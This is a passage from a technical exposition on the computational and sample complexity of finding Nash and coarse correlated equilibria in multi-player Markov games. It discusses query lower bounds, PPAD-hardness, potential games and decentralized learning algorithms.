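Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, and twenty have more than a million. Multi-Nash-VI's bound is proportional to the number of joint actions, so with S, H and ε as in the table, it grows from 2.1 × 10¹¹ episodes for ten players to 2.2 × 10¹⁴ for twenty.

Results on payoff queries show that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in general. A query specifies a joint action and returns every player's payoff. In a game with one state, one step and fixed rewards, an episode provides the same information, so a lower bound on queries is also a lower bound on episodes. If the players know the rewards in advance, a two-step game can encode the unknown payoffs in its transition probabilities instead.

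Yakov Babichenko's *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) studies games with n players who have two actions each. It proves that, for some constant ε > 0, every algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in n to find an ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every action a player takes with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of that player's best reply. An ε-Nash equilibrium only requires each player's average loss to be at most ε. A player who takes its best action 99% of the time, and otherwise takes one with a payoff 0.9 lower, loses 0.009 on average. This strategy is allowed in a 0.05-Nash equilibrium but not in a 0.05-well-supported one.

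For ordinary ε-Nash equilibria, Babichenko's bound requires ε to shrink in proportion to 1/n. In 2017, Xi Chen, Yu Cheng and Bo Tang removed this restriction by proving a lower bound of 2^(cn/log n) queries for some fixed ε, where c is a constant. In the same year, Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved that players who each know only their own payoffs must exchange exponentially many bits to find an approximate equilibrium, even if a small fraction of them may be far from their best replies. This also implies an exponential lower bound on queries, because the players could answer any query by announcing their payoffs.

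The fixed ε in these theorems is small. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has two actions, finding a 1/2-Nash equilibrium requires no queries. If every player chooses each action with equal probability, switching to the better action gains a player at most half the difference between the two actions' expected payoffs, which is at most 1/2.

*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games...* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) applies this result to Markov games. A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and one step, so any bound for ε-Nash equilibria that covers all general-sum Markov games must grow exponentially with the number of players.

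### Why a known game can still be hard to solve

With two players, the main obstacle is computing an equilibrium rather than collecting samples. If each player has 1,000 actions in a one-step game with fixed rewards, a million episodes are enough to try every joint action once. The players then know the game exactly, but they still have to compute an equilibrium. Sample bounds for Nash equilibria do not count this computation.

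Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty is finding one. NP-hardness usually describes problems in which a solution may not exist. Christos Papadimitriou introduced a different class, PPAD, in 1994. Its defining problem uses a huge directed graph whose nodes each have at most one edge in and one edge out. A short program lists any node's neighbours, and one known node has an edge out but none in. The path from that node must end somewhere, so at least one other end exists, but following the path to it may mean visiting exponentially many nodes.

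A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), proved PPAD-hardness for games with three players. Their proof combines small games that do arithmetic. A player's probability of choosing an action represents a number, and the payoffs force other players' probabilities to equal, say, the sum or product of two such numbers. Together, the small games compute a function whose fixed points reveal an end of the path, and any equilibrium of the combined game gives such a fixed point.

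Chen, Deng and Teng, in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2009), proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard for two-player games. Their theorem also covers ε-Nash equilibria when ε shrinks polynomially as the number of actions grows. It doesn't cover a fixed ε, for which Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had given a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm in 2003.

These results apply directly to Nash Q-learning, which solves a one-shot stage game at every update. The difficulty depends on the size of that game. One exact method goes through every pair of action sets the two players might use and solves a linear program for each. There are 225 pairs with four actions per player, as in Hu and Wellman's grid games, and about 1.1 trillion with twenty.

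### The 96-hour limit

In the October 2026 experiments of Adalat and colleagues, Nash Q-learning was too slow to finish anything but the stag hunt within the 96-hour limit.

The other seven tasks take place on grids, where two or three players chase one another, collect coins or claim territory. These tasks have many more states than the stag hunt, whose state records only the players' previous choices. Larger tables may therefore explain part of the delay, and the timeouts do not demonstrate PPAD-hardness.

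Selecting the equilibrium with the highest total payoff takes more computation than stopping at the first one found, because the solver must return several equilibria. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that finding an equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even for two players.

For the seven grid tasks, the study reports results from methods that solve no stage games, such as independent Q-learning. These methods are not generally guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Still, for the policies selected in each of the eight tasks, the total gain the study found from deviating was less than 0.05 in every task except a harvesting game, where it was 0.206. The search for deviations had a limited budget, so the true gains may be larger.

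### Games with a potential

Hardness in general leaves room for efficient algorithms in games with special structure. The most useful structure is a potential, a single function Φ of all the players' policies that changes by exactly as much as the value of any player who deviates:

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) = Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(π).

Games in which all players share the same rewards are the simplest potential games. In any potential game, a player who improves its own value also raises the potential function Φ, so the players cannot cycle. If each change gains a player more than ε, the number of changes is at most the range of Φ divided by ε. When no player can gain more than ε, the players have reached an ε-Nash equilibrium.

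This argument gives a sample bound if one player at a time learns a reply while the others keep their policies fixed. Each reply is a single-learner problem that takes on the order of SAᵢ/ε² episodes, ignoring the horizon. A round in which every player learns a reply therefore takes about S(A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε² episodes, and the number of rounds is of order 1/ε. Song, Mei and Bai proved a bound of this form, S(A₁ + … + Aₙ)/ε³ episodes ignoring other factors, which depends on the sum of the action counts rather than their product.

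A higher potential doesn't always mean higher payoffs. The stag hunt from the third section has a potential of 1 when both players hunt the stag, 3 when both hunt hares and 0 otherwise. The potential is highest at the hare equilibrium, where each player receives 3, compared with 4 at the stag equilibrium.

*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* extends the approach to players who see only their own noisy observations and do not communicate. Each player has its own state, which the others' actions don't affect, but the rewards depend on all the players. The players base their actions on a short window of recent observations and actions.

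This works if old information loses its influence at a steady rate ρ per step and the players encounter the relevant windows often enough. The sample and time bounds are then quasi-polynomial rather than exponential in the number of players, but they can still be large. If ρ = 0.5, a window of seven steps reduces the influence of older information to below 1%. With two observations and two actions, there are 8,192 such windows. If ρ = 0.1, the same reduction takes 44 steps, which gives about 10²⁶ windows.

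### Weakly acyclic and convex games

A game is weakly acyclic if, from any starting policies, some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium. It need not have a potential function. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives a finite-sample guarantee for such games in the infinite-horizon discounted setting. Each player sees the state and its own actions and rewards, and may not know that other players exist.

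The algorithm works in phases. During each phase, all players keep their policies fixed except for some exploration, so each faces a stable environment and can use ordinary Q-learning. At the end of the phase, a player keeps its policy if it looks like a best reply. Otherwise, the player keeps it with some fixed probability or switches to another policy chosen at random.

The chance of staying put prevents endless cycles. Suppose two players want to match actions but have chosen different ones. If both always switched, they would swap actions and fail to match again. If each stays put with probability 1/2, then half the time exactly one of them switches and they match.

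Weak acyclicity guarantees that a path to equilibrium exists, but the path may be long. A player with four actions in each of 72 states has about 2 × 10⁴³ policies that choose a fixed action in each state. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on a small grid, where both players had the same rewards, longer and more numerous phases made the players more likely to reach an equilibrium.

Convex Markov games extend ordinary Markov games instead of restricting them. A player's utility may be any concave function of how often the player takes each action in each state. The utility might, for instance, reward visiting all states equally often or imitating an expert. Such a utility does not split into an immediate reward plus a future value, so the Nash backup does not apply.

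*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) shows that Nash equilibria nevertheless have a simple characterisation in these games and a wider class, provided every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. If no small change to a player's policy improves that player's utility, no large change does either. The Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the joint policies that no player's gradient step would change.

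Equilibria are still hard to find despite this characterisation, because ordinary Markov games are a special case and their hardness results still apply. Gradient steps may also circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Barakat and colleagues obtain sample bounds only when the utilities also have a potential. Their policy-gradient method then finds an ε-Nash equilibrium using on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples from a simulator, or 1/ε⁵ from online play. Both bounds grow faster than the 1/ε³ bound for ordinary potential games, but they cover objectives that rewards alone cannot express.

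### Settling for correlated equilibria

In games without such structure, players can aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. In a one-shot game with a manageable number of joint actions, a linear program finds one quickly. V-learning and Q-FTRL can learn one without the number of samples growing exponentially with the number of players. With S, H and ε as before, Q-FTRL's bound is 58 million samples for ten players with two actions each, and 115 million for twenty.

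In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players commit to following a shared signal before they see it. In the previous example of two manufacturers, a shared coin chose between standards X and Y, which gave each manufacturer an expected payoff of 0.75. Suppose they see how the coin lands before deciding whether to enter the market. If it lands on X, manufacturer 2 expects only 0.5 from entering and would prefer to stay out for 0.6. Following the coin is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

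Correlation also doesn't help if the policy has to be stationary. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) studies discounted games in which two players take turns. Only one player has a choice in each state, so there is nothing to correlate, and coarse correlated equilibria are equivalent to Nash equilibria. An algorithm that found stationary coarse correlated equilibria in all discounted games would therefore find stationary Nash equilibria in these turn-based games.

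"The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games" proves that computing an ε-approximate stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard for a discount factor of 1/2 and some fixed ε, provided that the equilibrium must hold from every state. If it only has to hold from a given starting distribution, the proof relies on an unproven conjecture about PPAD. In one-shot games, by contrast, even exact coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute.

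Letting policies depend on the time step removes the difficulty, because the players can cut the game short and solve it backwards, as in the previous section. Daskalakis and colleagues multiply values by 1 − γ, and on that scale ten steps are more than enough for ε = 0.01 when the discount factor is 1/2. In a turn-taking game, only one player has to pick its best action at each backward step, so the result is even an approximate Nash equilibrium. The five-step cycle in Zinkevich and colleagues' game from the third section is an exact equilibrium with time-dependent policies.

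When the game is unknown, the players must also explore. Daskalakis and colleagues' SPoCMAR algorithm learns an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, and the number of samples it needs grows linearly with the number of players. Its policies depend only on the state and the time step, whereas V-learning's output also depends on the history of the episode. The players can run SPoCMAR without a central controller if they share random draws.
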